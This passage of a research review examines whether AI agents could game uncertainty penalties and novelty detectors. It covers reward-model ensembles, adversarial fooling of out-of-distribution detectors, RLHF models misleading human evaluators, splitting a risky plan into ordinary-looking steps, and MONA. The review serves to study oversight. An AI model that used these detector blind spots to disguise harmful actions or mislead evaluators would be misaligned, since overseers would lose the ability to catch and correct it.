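Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, applied the idea of penalizing uncertainty, used in methods such as MOPO, to language models. Their ensembles had five members that shared one pretrained model and differed only in small add-on sets of weights, called LoRA adapters. This takes little compute, but the members tend to end up alike, so they added a training term that favours adapters whose weights point in different directions.

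The additional diversity improved the uncertainty estimate. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly as the policy's KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from over-optimized ones, which mostly appeared between 50 and 100. With the diverse adapters, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range. Accuracy on the conversation data was also higher, at 72.0 percent for the diverse ensemble compared with 68.5 percent for a single fully fine-tuned model.

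Zhai and colleagues then compared training on the ensemble's mean with training on the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They trained a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The reward models had about 350 million parameters, and the gold model, which had also labelled the training pairs, had 6 billion. When they trained on the mean, the gold score rose and then fell substantially. When they added the penalty, disagreement stayed within a narrow range and the gold score no longer fell, across four random seeds. The ensemble's own score ended up lower than without the penalty, which is consistent with the missing part of the score having come from errors.

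This is the most favourable result for disagreement penalties among the studies described here, and it comes from a policy trained directly against the penalty. Its main weakness is that the gold model labelled the data, so the ensemble could not learn any bias of human raters, and a habit that the gold model also overvalued would have counted as an improvement. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty can be too conservative about good responses just outside the familiar range.

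Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. A reward model first converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. They define the uncertainty as

u = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

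where M summarizes the embeddings of all the training responses and b is a constant. The value is small when the training data contained many responses with similar embeddings. As a simple case, suppose all embeddings have length 1 and M includes the usual small correction of 1. A response whose embedding points the same way as those of 99 training responses gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one that points in a direction absent from the data gets b. They prove that the reward model's error stays within u plus a constant with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

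They tested this estimate by training a policy against an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the truth. During training, the gap between learned and gold reward grew, and the embedding-based uncertainty grew with it. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did less well. On Reddit summaries, its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help. This may be partly because the gap reflected the 7-billion-parameter model's errors, while the disagreement was between smaller models with their own errors.

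They then trained policies on human preferences and had a mix of GPT-4 and human labellers compare the responses. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained with a penalty from the embedding-based estimate won 50 percent of comparisons with the unpenalized policy and lost 30 percent. Against the policy penalized using the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models, it won 64 percent and lost 26 percent. These two results suggest that the ensemble penalty did no better than no penalty, though pairwise comparisons do not always combine in this way. On conversation data, the policy with the embedding-based penalty won by smaller margins, 33.5 percent to 27 against no penalty and 39.5 to 31 against the ensemble penalty.

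The full method of Zhang and colleagues applies pessimism to the policy as a whole rather than to each response. A separate penalty for each response assumes that the reward model is wrong in the worst way for that response, and these assumptions can contradict each other. For example, the penalty for a long response may assume that the weight on length is too high, while the penalty for a short one assumes that the same weight is too low. The method therefore looks for the single set of weights, within the plausible range, that is worst for the policy's responses on average. It also compares these responses with reference answers of reasonable quality.

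On Reddit summaries, this method beat unpenalized training by 75 percent to 18 percent. When unpenalized training also used the reference answers, the lead narrowed to 55 percent versus 39 percent, so much of the original margin came from those answers. The remaining lead is the better estimate of what handling uncertainty contributed.

### Three ways to use an ensemble, compared under training

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, compared the mean, the minimum and a disagreement penalty in the same training set-up. Each ensemble had five reward models built from the same pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, and the penalty was half the variance of their scores. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on conversation prompts, and a language model judged its responses against GPT-4o's. The policy won 14.6 percent of these comparisons before training.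 The table gives the highest win rate it reached before declining and the number of training steps it took to get there.

| Reward used in training | Steps to highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | 960 | 54.7% |

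All three ensembles delayed the decline by the same amount, so the delay seems to have come from using five models rather than from penalizing their disagreement. The win rates differ by a few points, and Sun and colleagues report them without error margins.

Another of their tests may explain why the penalty added so little. The ensemble disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on data unlike its training material, including mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. A penalty that is nearly equal for every response lowers all the scores by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so training on the penalized score is almost the same as training on the mean. Poor estimates of uncertainty can therefore make a penalty useless even before the policy has adapted to it.

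Sun and colleagues propose a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They measure a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of other recent responses, reasoning that a response is uncertain if its reward is easy to confuse with theirs. The estimate was lower on ordinary chat than on the unfamiliar data, and training with it gave the highest win rate. The advantage in steps is less certain. Every step count they report is a multiple of 64, which suggests that they evaluated the policy every 64 steps. If so, the lead over the ensembles is a single evaluation.

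Their definition of uncertainty also has a possible weakness, because overestimating a response's reward can reduce its uncertainty penalty. Overlap falls when a response's mean reward is far from the others, whatever the reason. For example, two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but about 0.14 if the means are 4 points apart. With their penalty weight of 10, a typical response loses up to 10 points, while one that the model wrongly rates 4 points higher loses about 1.4. The effect fades as more such responses enter the comparison set. The method still did best in this test, although its win rate also declined eventually.

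The penalty's weight also affected the results. At a weight of zero, they were close to those of an ordinary reward model, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

### Evaluators from different families

Combining language models from different developers provides diversity with less compute than pretraining five reward models from scratch. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems without using the known answers as a reward. An evaluator read each solution together with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

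When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost as quickly as when it was trained on the known answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The written reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the problem, but the evaluator still accepted it.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, namely the model itself and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but the late collapse happened again. The policy learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators rewarded even though the solutions were wrong.

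The reward included no penalty for disagreement, but averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities has a similar effect. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm is about −1.16, the same as if all four had given it 0.31. The plain average of the probabilities would be about 0.75. With logarithms, a solution gets close to the highest possible reward only if all four evaluators are nearly certain of it. A reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls therefore suggests that the evaluators increasingly agreed on wrong answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, and its standards as an evaluator could have changed along with its solutions.

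A small amount of outside information did help. Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-evaluation and gave the evaluator the correct answers to a fraction of the problems. With 10 percent of the answers, accuracy remained stable through long training, and with 1 percent it degraded only slightly. Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error the judges share, which suggests that outside information would help, but not that so little would be enough.

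The logarithm in the reward may be part of the reason. On most problems, a mistaken evaluator might give "Yes" a probability near 0.99 for right and wrong solutions alike, so they earn almost the same reward and training barely favours either. When the evaluator has the answer, it might give a wrong solution 0.01, which costs that solution about 4.6 points compared with a right one. Larger differences have more effect on training, so a few checked problems can count for as much as many unchecked ones. School mathematics is also a favourable case, because each problem has one answer that anyone can look up. An overseer judging how useful an action will be weeks later has few such answers.

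### A cautious starting point

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can make reward hacking worse. The caution they study is training that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, not a penalty on disagreement. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on preference pairs, with a setting β that controls how strongly it is kept close. They then trained it further against the mean of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics as a measure of true quality. Their measure of damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

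This workshop paper tests three conditions on one family of models, and its evidence is weak. The perfect correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report means little, because three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six. Their measure of damage compares the growth of the learned reward with the growth of accuracy and counts only the periods when the reward is ahead, which excludes most of the training. At the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting score close to zero. β also controlled how tightly the later training held the model to its starting point, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the earlier stage.

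The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces the variety of the model's responses and so makes exploitable errors easier to reach. But the three models had almost the same variety when the later training began, with an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82, and the paper's proof implies that variety increases with β. Disagreement between the reward models was higher where the reported damage was greater, at 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and this finding is the most relevant to uncertainty penalties. If the pattern is real, a penalty on disagreement would have pushed training toward less damage.

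### Telling uncertainty gaming from ordinary over-optimization

Over-optimization counts as uncertainty gaming only if the policy ends up in the uncertainty estimator's blind spots. The strongest evidence for that would come from training with the penalty, since the policy is then rewarded for low uncertainty estimates.

| Study | Did training penalize uncertainty? | Disagreement or uncertainty where quality fell |
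|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues, acquired habits | No | Members favoured the same habits |
| Zhang and colleagues, test of estimators | No | No steady rise for one ensemble on summaries |
| Rentschler and Roberts | No | Most evaluators endorsed wrong solutions |
| Sahoo and colleagues | No | Higher where reported damage was greater |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Not part of the comparison |
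| Zhai and colleagues | Yes | Stayed low, and quality did not fall |

Two of these studies show policies moving to errors that an ensemble largely shares. Eisenstein and colleagues trace this through specific habits and give an example of a wordy, unhelpful response that every reward model in the ensemble rated positively. Rentschler and Roberts find the same pattern with evaluators from several developers. The results are more worrying for an overseer that relies on disagreement because the policies in both studies were maximizing an average and reached these shared errors without a separate incentive to keep disagreement low.

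Zhang and colleagues show that an ensemble's disagreement can fail to keep up with a growing error. But the policy in their test was trained against a different reward model, so it had not adapted to the ensemble. The results of Sahoo and colleagues are at most evidence of ordinary over-optimization.

In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, which comes closest to a direct test, a policy trained against a disagreement penalty still got worse. The comparison does not show why. The policy may have found responses that all five reward models overrated, the penalty may have been too small, or the disagreement may have been too uniform from the start to matter. Zhai and colleagues trained against a penalty and saw no decline, which shows that gaming is not inevitable, at least with small models and labels from a gold model.

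An experiment could separate these explanations by recording predicted reward, disagreement and an independent measure of quality throughout a penalized run. Low disagreement alone would not settle the question, because a successful penalty also produces it. If quality falls while disagreement rises, the penalty is too weak, and a larger k may be enough. If disagreement stays flat or declines as quality falls, the policy has moved into blind spots, and a larger k would strengthen the incentive to stay there.

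## Can an unfamiliar action be made to look familiar?

The input to a novelty detector is a representation of an action, such as a line in a log, a list of measured features, a neural network's internal summary or the agent's own description of its plan. Each of these leaves something out, and the detector cannot distinguish two actions that differ only in what is omitted. Better training cannot fix this, because the information is missing, but it may help when the representation does contain the difference and the detector still misjudges the action.

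### Four actions and two recorded features

Suppose the server overseer's detector records only the type of command and the amount of data affected for each action. The table also lists each action's true value in hours of work saved, which the detector does not have.

| Action | Command | Data affected | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old logs | delete | 40 GB | 5 |
| Delete the only backup of the customer database | delete | 40 GB | −200 |
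| Copy files to an idle machine | copy | 40 GB | 2 |
| Rewrite the replication settings everywhere | configure | 900 GB | −20 |

The detector correctly treats the replication change as unfamiliar, because no past action combined that command with so much data. But clearing the logs and deleting the backup have identical entries, although clearing the logs is routine and deleting the backup could leave the company unable to recover its customer records.

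A rule g assigns a novelty score to φ(a), the record of an action a. If φ(a) = φ(b), the two actions get the same score, whatever g is. Any threshold therefore either sends the engineer both the backup deletion and every log clean-up of that size, or lets them all through. More training examples, a larger network or an ensemble would change g but not φ, so none of them can separate the deletion from the clean-ups.

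The overseer could treat every action with this record as dangerous. It predicts a value of 5 hours for both actions, which overrates the backup deletion by 205 hours, so u would have to be at least 205 to cover the error. With k = 1, an ordinary log clean-up would then score −200 or lower.

If backup deletions had been rare, a calibration test on past actions would not suggest such a large u. The test also would not predict how often a trained agent chooses them. Deleting the backup is harmful but earns the same reward as deleting old logs, so the overseer gives the agent no reason to prefer or avoid it. Once the agent has cleared all the old logs, deleting the backup may be the easiest way to earn that reward again.

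If the log also showed whether any other system depends on the files, the two actions would have different entries and a threshold could separate them. Some other pairs of actions would still have identical entries, though probably fewer. The added information also has to come from a source that the agent's training does not shape. The agent's own description is the weakest source in this respect, because training can change the description without changing the action.

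The overseer's record of its decisions can have a similar gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" does not distinguish work that somebody checked from work that they accepted without checking. A detector fitted to such a record would treat both as familiar.

### What each type of detector measures

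One type of detector uses confidence. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, for a network that sorts images into classes. This detector treats an image as unfamiliar if the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold. Detectors for language models often work similarly, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), with a confidence score based on word probabilities or the model's internal representations.

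Confidence measures how strongly the network prefers one answer, not how close the input is to the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) cites an earlier proof that a common type of network becomes overconfident far from its training data. Such a network computes a function made of straight-line pieces, so one class's lead in score over another usually grows in proportion to distance once the input is far enough out. With two classes, a lead of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62 percent. Ten times as far out, the lead would be about 5 and the confidence above 99 percent, though the network has no more evidence than before.

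Another type measures distance in feature space. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the training examples of each class form a cloud of points in the network's internal features. The detector measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cloud's centre, relative to the cloud's spread:

d(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

f(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the centre of class c and Σ describes the spread. The embedding-based estimate that Zhang and colleagues used for reward models belongs to the same family. A distance detector misses any difference that the features leave out, and a network tends to keep only what its training task required. If the overseer's training never required it to tell a log file from a backup, the two may lie close together in feature space even though their names appear in the raw log.

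A third approach fits a model of how probable each input is and flags improbable ones. This can fail because the most probable input need not be a typical one. Suppose 90 percent of the commands in ordinary maintenance are restarts, 10 percent are status checks, and the model treats commands as independent. A log of 100 restarts is then about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular log with 90 restarts and 10 status checks. The detector would rate it as more familiar than any other log of that length. Yet only about one in 38,000 ordinary logs of 100 commands would consist entirely of restarts, and that many restarts might bring the service down.

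### From natural to worst-case images

Most detailed measurements of how detectors fail when someone deliberately searches for inputs that fool them come from images. Chen et al. and Bitterwolf et al. both used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar images. They tested each detector on natural photographs from other collections, then on versions of those photographs altered to be as hard as possible for that detector.

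The changes were so small that a person would still see the same object. Chen and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most one of 255 brightness steps, and Bitterwolf and colleagues allowed about two and a half. The table shows the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent is no better than chance.

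| Study | Detector | Natural | Worst case found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Confidence | 91.6% | 10.3% | not computed |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance | 88.5% | 32.5% | not computed |
| Chen and colleagues | Confidence, trained with unfamiliar images | 98.6% | 34.3% | not computed |
| Chen and colleagues | Confidence, trained with worst-case images | 98.6% | 92.7% | not computed |
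| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Confidence, trained with unfamiliar images | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Confidence, trained with worst-case images | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Certificate, on 80% of training outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Certificate, on all training outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images and also altered the familiar images to look strange, which accounts for part of the fall. Bitterwolf and colleagues altered only the unfamiliar ones, and their figures in the table are for CIFAR-100, a collection that closely resembles CIFAR-10.

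Several of the worst-case figures are far below 50 percent, so the detector usually rated the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the familiar one. In practice, an overseer has to set a threshold for accepting images. When Chen and colleagues set theirs to accept 95 percent of familiar images, their best ordinary detector wrongly accepted 4 percent of natural unfamiliar images and 99 percent of worst-case ones.

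Robust training, which includes worst-case images in the training data, reduced the share of worst-case images the detector accepted from 99 percent to 42 percent. This is a large improvement, but the detector is still a poor safeguard. The gain also depended on the task. For traffic signs, which look unlike the other images in the test, the ordinary detector accepted 14 percent of worst-case images and the robust one less than 1 percent. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as the familiar images, the robust detector still accepted 88.5 percent.

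When the detector was trained on worst-case versions of only the familiar CIFAR-10 images, the probability of a correct ranking was 66.7 percent. Adding natural unfamiliar images to the training raised it to 78.4 percent, and altering those in the same way raised it to 91.3 percent. So the training had to include disguised unfamiliar images, not just ordinary ones.

A certificate gives a bound that no search can exceed. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network can take for any permitted change to the image. For example, if x and y each lie within 0.01 of 0.5, a unit that computes 3x − 2y must give a result between 0.45 and 0.55. At the last layer, this gives an upper limit on the network's confidence, and training lowers that limit for unfamiliar images.

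The guarantee is useful because a failed search proves little. Bitterwolf and colleagues found nothing that took the detector trained on worst-case images below 74.5 percent, but its guaranteed minimum is zero, so its true worst case could be anywhere in between. For the fully certified detector, the two figures are nearly equal, at 54.7 and 54.2 percent. Certification reduced its performance on natural images to 70.0 percent, well below an ordinary network's 84.3 percent, but the network's accuracy at its main task stayed at about 90 percent.

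As with robust training, certificates worked best when familiar and unfamiliar images were very different. A network trained on photographs of house numbers was guaranteed to rank them above CIFAR-10 images at least 98.1 percent of the time. A network trained on handwritten digits ranked digits above handwritten letters 99.0 percent of the time when the images were unaltered, but its guaranteed rate was only 3.3 percent, with much larger changes permitted than in the house-number test.

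Chen and colleagues also ran the detectors on familiar images altered to make the network choose the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 the detectors flagged between 4 and 13 percent of them, at a threshold that flags 5 percent of unaltered images. Chen and colleagues consider this correct, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. For an overseer, the result means that an action can exploit an error in the predicted value m without looking novel, even if the agent has never been trained against a detector and nothing else has selected the action for looking familiar.

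### What carries over to agents

The image tests are in some ways harder on the detector than an agent's training is. Both searches used the detector's internal workings, whereas an agent in training usually receives only a score. Unlike an altered photograph, an agent's action must also complete the task or at least appear to, which rules out many possible disguises.

The tests are milder in another respect, because the images could change by only a few brightness steps, while an agent can choose different commands, a different order or a different description.

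Certificates are the hardest part to transfer from images to commands, because they need a definition of a small change that preserves meaning. Changing every pixel in an image by one step doesn't change what the image shows, but changing one word in a file path can turn a log clean-up into the deletion of a backup. A certificate covering all commands that differ by one word would therefore treat harmless and harmful commands alike.

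The gap between the two kinds of test is probably the most transferable finding. A detector may recognise nearly all the unfamiliar actions in an agent's past behaviour and still fail on actions found by searching for ones it accepts. We cannot predict from the image results how large that gap would be for commands or text.

### People judging a trained model

A human overseer also works from a representation, which is whatever they have time to read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF usually means training against a reward model.

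They used two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from either a task-specific reward model or a general one trained on the preferences of chatbot users. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

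The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students who could program in Python. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
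|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain their errors, since they used the full three minutes for questions, spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for at least 71 percent of evaluators in every setting, though the programming result comes from only ten people.

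The time limit probably mattered a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had access to the evidence but not enough time to read most of it, so they had to rely on the model's argument and the excerpts it quoted.

A detector that reads the model's internal activity did no better. In earlier work, this method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but Wen and colleagues found it little better than random guessing on the wrong programs in this experiment. Its success on planted flaws was therefore no evidence that it could detect flaws that arose in training.

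### A dispute about the cause

The human results have been influential, but there are serious doubts about the training behind them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, and the model itself saw only about the first 480 tokens of it. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of them as lacking enough information to answer the question.

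They reran the setting with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported, and about 98 percent of the trained model's answers were the same letter. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose.

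To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model but removed the passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the passages accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on other details of the set-up.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point reasonably describes some overseers, but it does not fit well with the original paper's claim to study ordinary training. The original paper also did not mention either restriction.

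Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human measurements, so their critique does not overturn them. The critique also applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. So the programming result is the better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to notice, and the question-answering results are weak evidence about well-designed training.

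The question-answering experiment illustrates the problem in the four-action table. Without the passage, a reward model cannot check claims about the story, so it can rate a true and a false argument equally highly. The passage is the richer observation that lets it tell them apart.

### Did the evaluators become less confident?

An overseer who becomes less accurate can still be safe if they notice and abstain. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate their confidence on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent, with 50 meaning unsure. On the question-answering task, evaluators marked more wrong answers as right with full confidence after the model was trained. On the programming task, wrong answers marked as right increased mostly at 75 percent confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard. Neither pattern suggests that the evaluators' doubt rose to match their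 errors.

But the payments discouraged evaluators from admitting doubt. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with 75 percent confidence. A wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right could therefore expect $5 for reporting full confidence, $3 for 75 percent and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities, and evaluators might have answered "unsure" more often if it hadn't lowered their expected pay.

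In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model only on whether its answers were correct. Its arguments were generally unconvincing and led people to choose "unsure". This fits the idea that rewarding persuasive arguments removes the signs that would have made an evaluator hesitate.

People can miss such signs even when training hasn't removed them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. The study shows mistakes that an agent's training could exploit, but it doesn't show that training would exploit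 them, because the experimenters chose the defects.

An overseer's confidence also depends on how a system presents its work. In fact-checking experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and excerpts. Language models acting as overseers may err in the other direction. Across 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that elaborate accounts of how an agent had worked made some of these overseers confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible in those tasks, so the study did not test disguises that hide it.

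### Is learned disguise an established result?

None of these experiments trains an agent against a novelty penalty and observes it learning to disguise unfamiliar actions, so it remains an inference that an agent would. Chen and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a direct search finds disguised inputs. Wen and colleagues report that training against a proxy for human approval made errors harder to notice, but their reward included no penalty for novelty or uncertainty.

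The inference is plausible, since a novelty penalty makes training favour actions that look familiar. How often an agent would learn to disguise a harmful action depends on whether it ever produces a version that the detector fails to flag, and on how well it could score by doing familiar work properly.

The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues shows that it can matter a lot whether a model has an honest way to earn reward. Training improved accuracy rather than persuasion when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. A novelty penalty might work the same way while the agent has useful routine work to do. The risk of gaming is probably greatest when that work runs out, as it does for the server agent once it has cleared the old logs.

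## Can a risky plan pass as a series of ordinary steps?

An overseer that scores one action at a time can judge each action correctly and still miss that the plan is risky. If it limits only the risk of each step, small risks can add up unnoticed over many steps. Familiar actions that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. In both cases, the overseer's estimated uncertainty can stay low throughout.

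### Small risks over many steps

Suppose the server overseer permits any action that has less than a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, and the agent carries out a plan of ten steps with a 2 percent chance each. If the steps fail independently, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

Each step is well within the limit, but the plan carries more than three times the risk the engineer would accept from a single action. The table shows how the total risk grows and what limit per step would keep it at 5 percent.

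| Steps in the plan | Total risk at 2% per step | Limit per step for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.05% |

The ten steps, each with a 2 percent risk of failure, may not be independent. If they all rely on the same assumption, so that they fail together or not at all, the plan's risk is also 2 percent. If no two can fail in the same run, it is 20 percent. An overseer that doesn't know how the failures are related can add up the steps' risks, because the plan's risk never exceeds that sum.

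A stricter limit requires a better estimator. As a rule of thumb, someone who has seen an action go well n times without a failure can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. The engineer would need about 600 harmless cases of an action to show that it meets the limit for a ten-step plan, and about 6,000 for a 100-step plan. She may have that many for log clean-ups, but not for unusual actions.

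Small risks that add up over many steps are mainly a problem for thresholds, including thresholds for abstaining. Suppose each of ten steps has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 200 hours of work. An overseer that subtracts expected harm from each step's score deducts 4 hours per step, or 40 hours in total. That is slightly more than the plan's average loss, which is about 37 hours if the harm can happen only once. The total deduction grows with the length of the plan, as it should, unless the overseer rounds the 2 percent risk down to zero.

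### Familiar actions in new combinations

The engineer has often seen an agent pause the nightly backup, move a database to a new machine, or wipe an old machine for reuse. Each step is safe in its usual setting. Pausing the backup is harmless while the database is intact, a faulty move is harmless while the old copy exists, and wiping the old machine is harmless if there is a recent backup. But an agent that does all three in a row leaves the company with a single, untested copy of its newest data. Scoring each step separately will not reveal this danger, because it comes from the combination.

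Possible sequences of actions quickly outnumber those the overseer has seen. With 100 familiar actions, there are one million ordered triples (100 × 100 × 100) and ten billion sequences of five. A log of 50,000 actions contains 49,998 runs of three consecutive actions, so it covers at most 5 percent of the possible triples, and in practice far less because routine work repeats the same runs.

A novelty detector that examined combinations of actions would find almost all of them new, but most would be harmless. An agent may never have restarted a process, cleared the logs and checked a certificate in exactly that order, yet nobody needs to review that sequence. To be useful, the overseer has to predict which actions affect one another, and that takes knowledge of how the system works rather than a count of past events.

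Seeing the history helps the overseer. If it knows that the backup is paused and the database was moved an hour ago, wiping the old machine no longer looks routine. But this warning comes only at the last step, and the earlier steps still look ordinary when the overseer scores them. Training that rewards the agent for the outcome of the whole run can reinforce those early steps because of what they make possible later.

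### Reinforcing each step by its own reward

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that part of the incentive. It targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and in which at least two steps are needed together to earn that total, with none of them enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that earns a high reward.

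The ten independent risks above do not meet the definition of a multi-step hack, because no step depends on another for its reward. MONA does not protect against them, since an agent trained with MONA will take all ten if the overseer approves of each step. MONA might help with the backup example, provided the agent would gain from the combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the reward for its current step plus the rewards for all later ones:

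r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Through this sum, a high reward at step three can reinforce what the agent did at step one. MONA's myopic optimization drops the later rewards from this sum. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

I(s, a) + A(s, a)

I is the reward for the action's immediate results. A is the approval, a foresight reward the overseer sets before seeing any outcome.

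One of the MONA experiments shows how this changes the incentive. A language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the reward for the tests counts one tenth as much as the reward for passing them. As an example with invented figures, suppose an evaluator gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.8, and the model's program would pass 60 percent of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones.

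| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the total reward across both steps, so it favours easy tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the rewards for the tests, and thorough tests score 0.01 higher. The evaluator only has to rate easy tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't realise that they would make the second step trivial.

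An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if the approval guides it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A equals the future reward an expert could expect after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. It can do better because it picks the best action at each step, while the expert may not. If A comes from a perfect expert, the agent is optimal.

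These proofs measure success by the task's reward, even if that reward is faulty. A perfect expert at earning a faulty reward would exploit its faults, and approval based on how much reward that expert could go on to earn would teach the agent to do the same. MONA's safety therefore depends on an overseer that does not value an action for the hack it makes possible, either because it disapproves of the hack or because it never thought of it.

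### The theorem on control incentives

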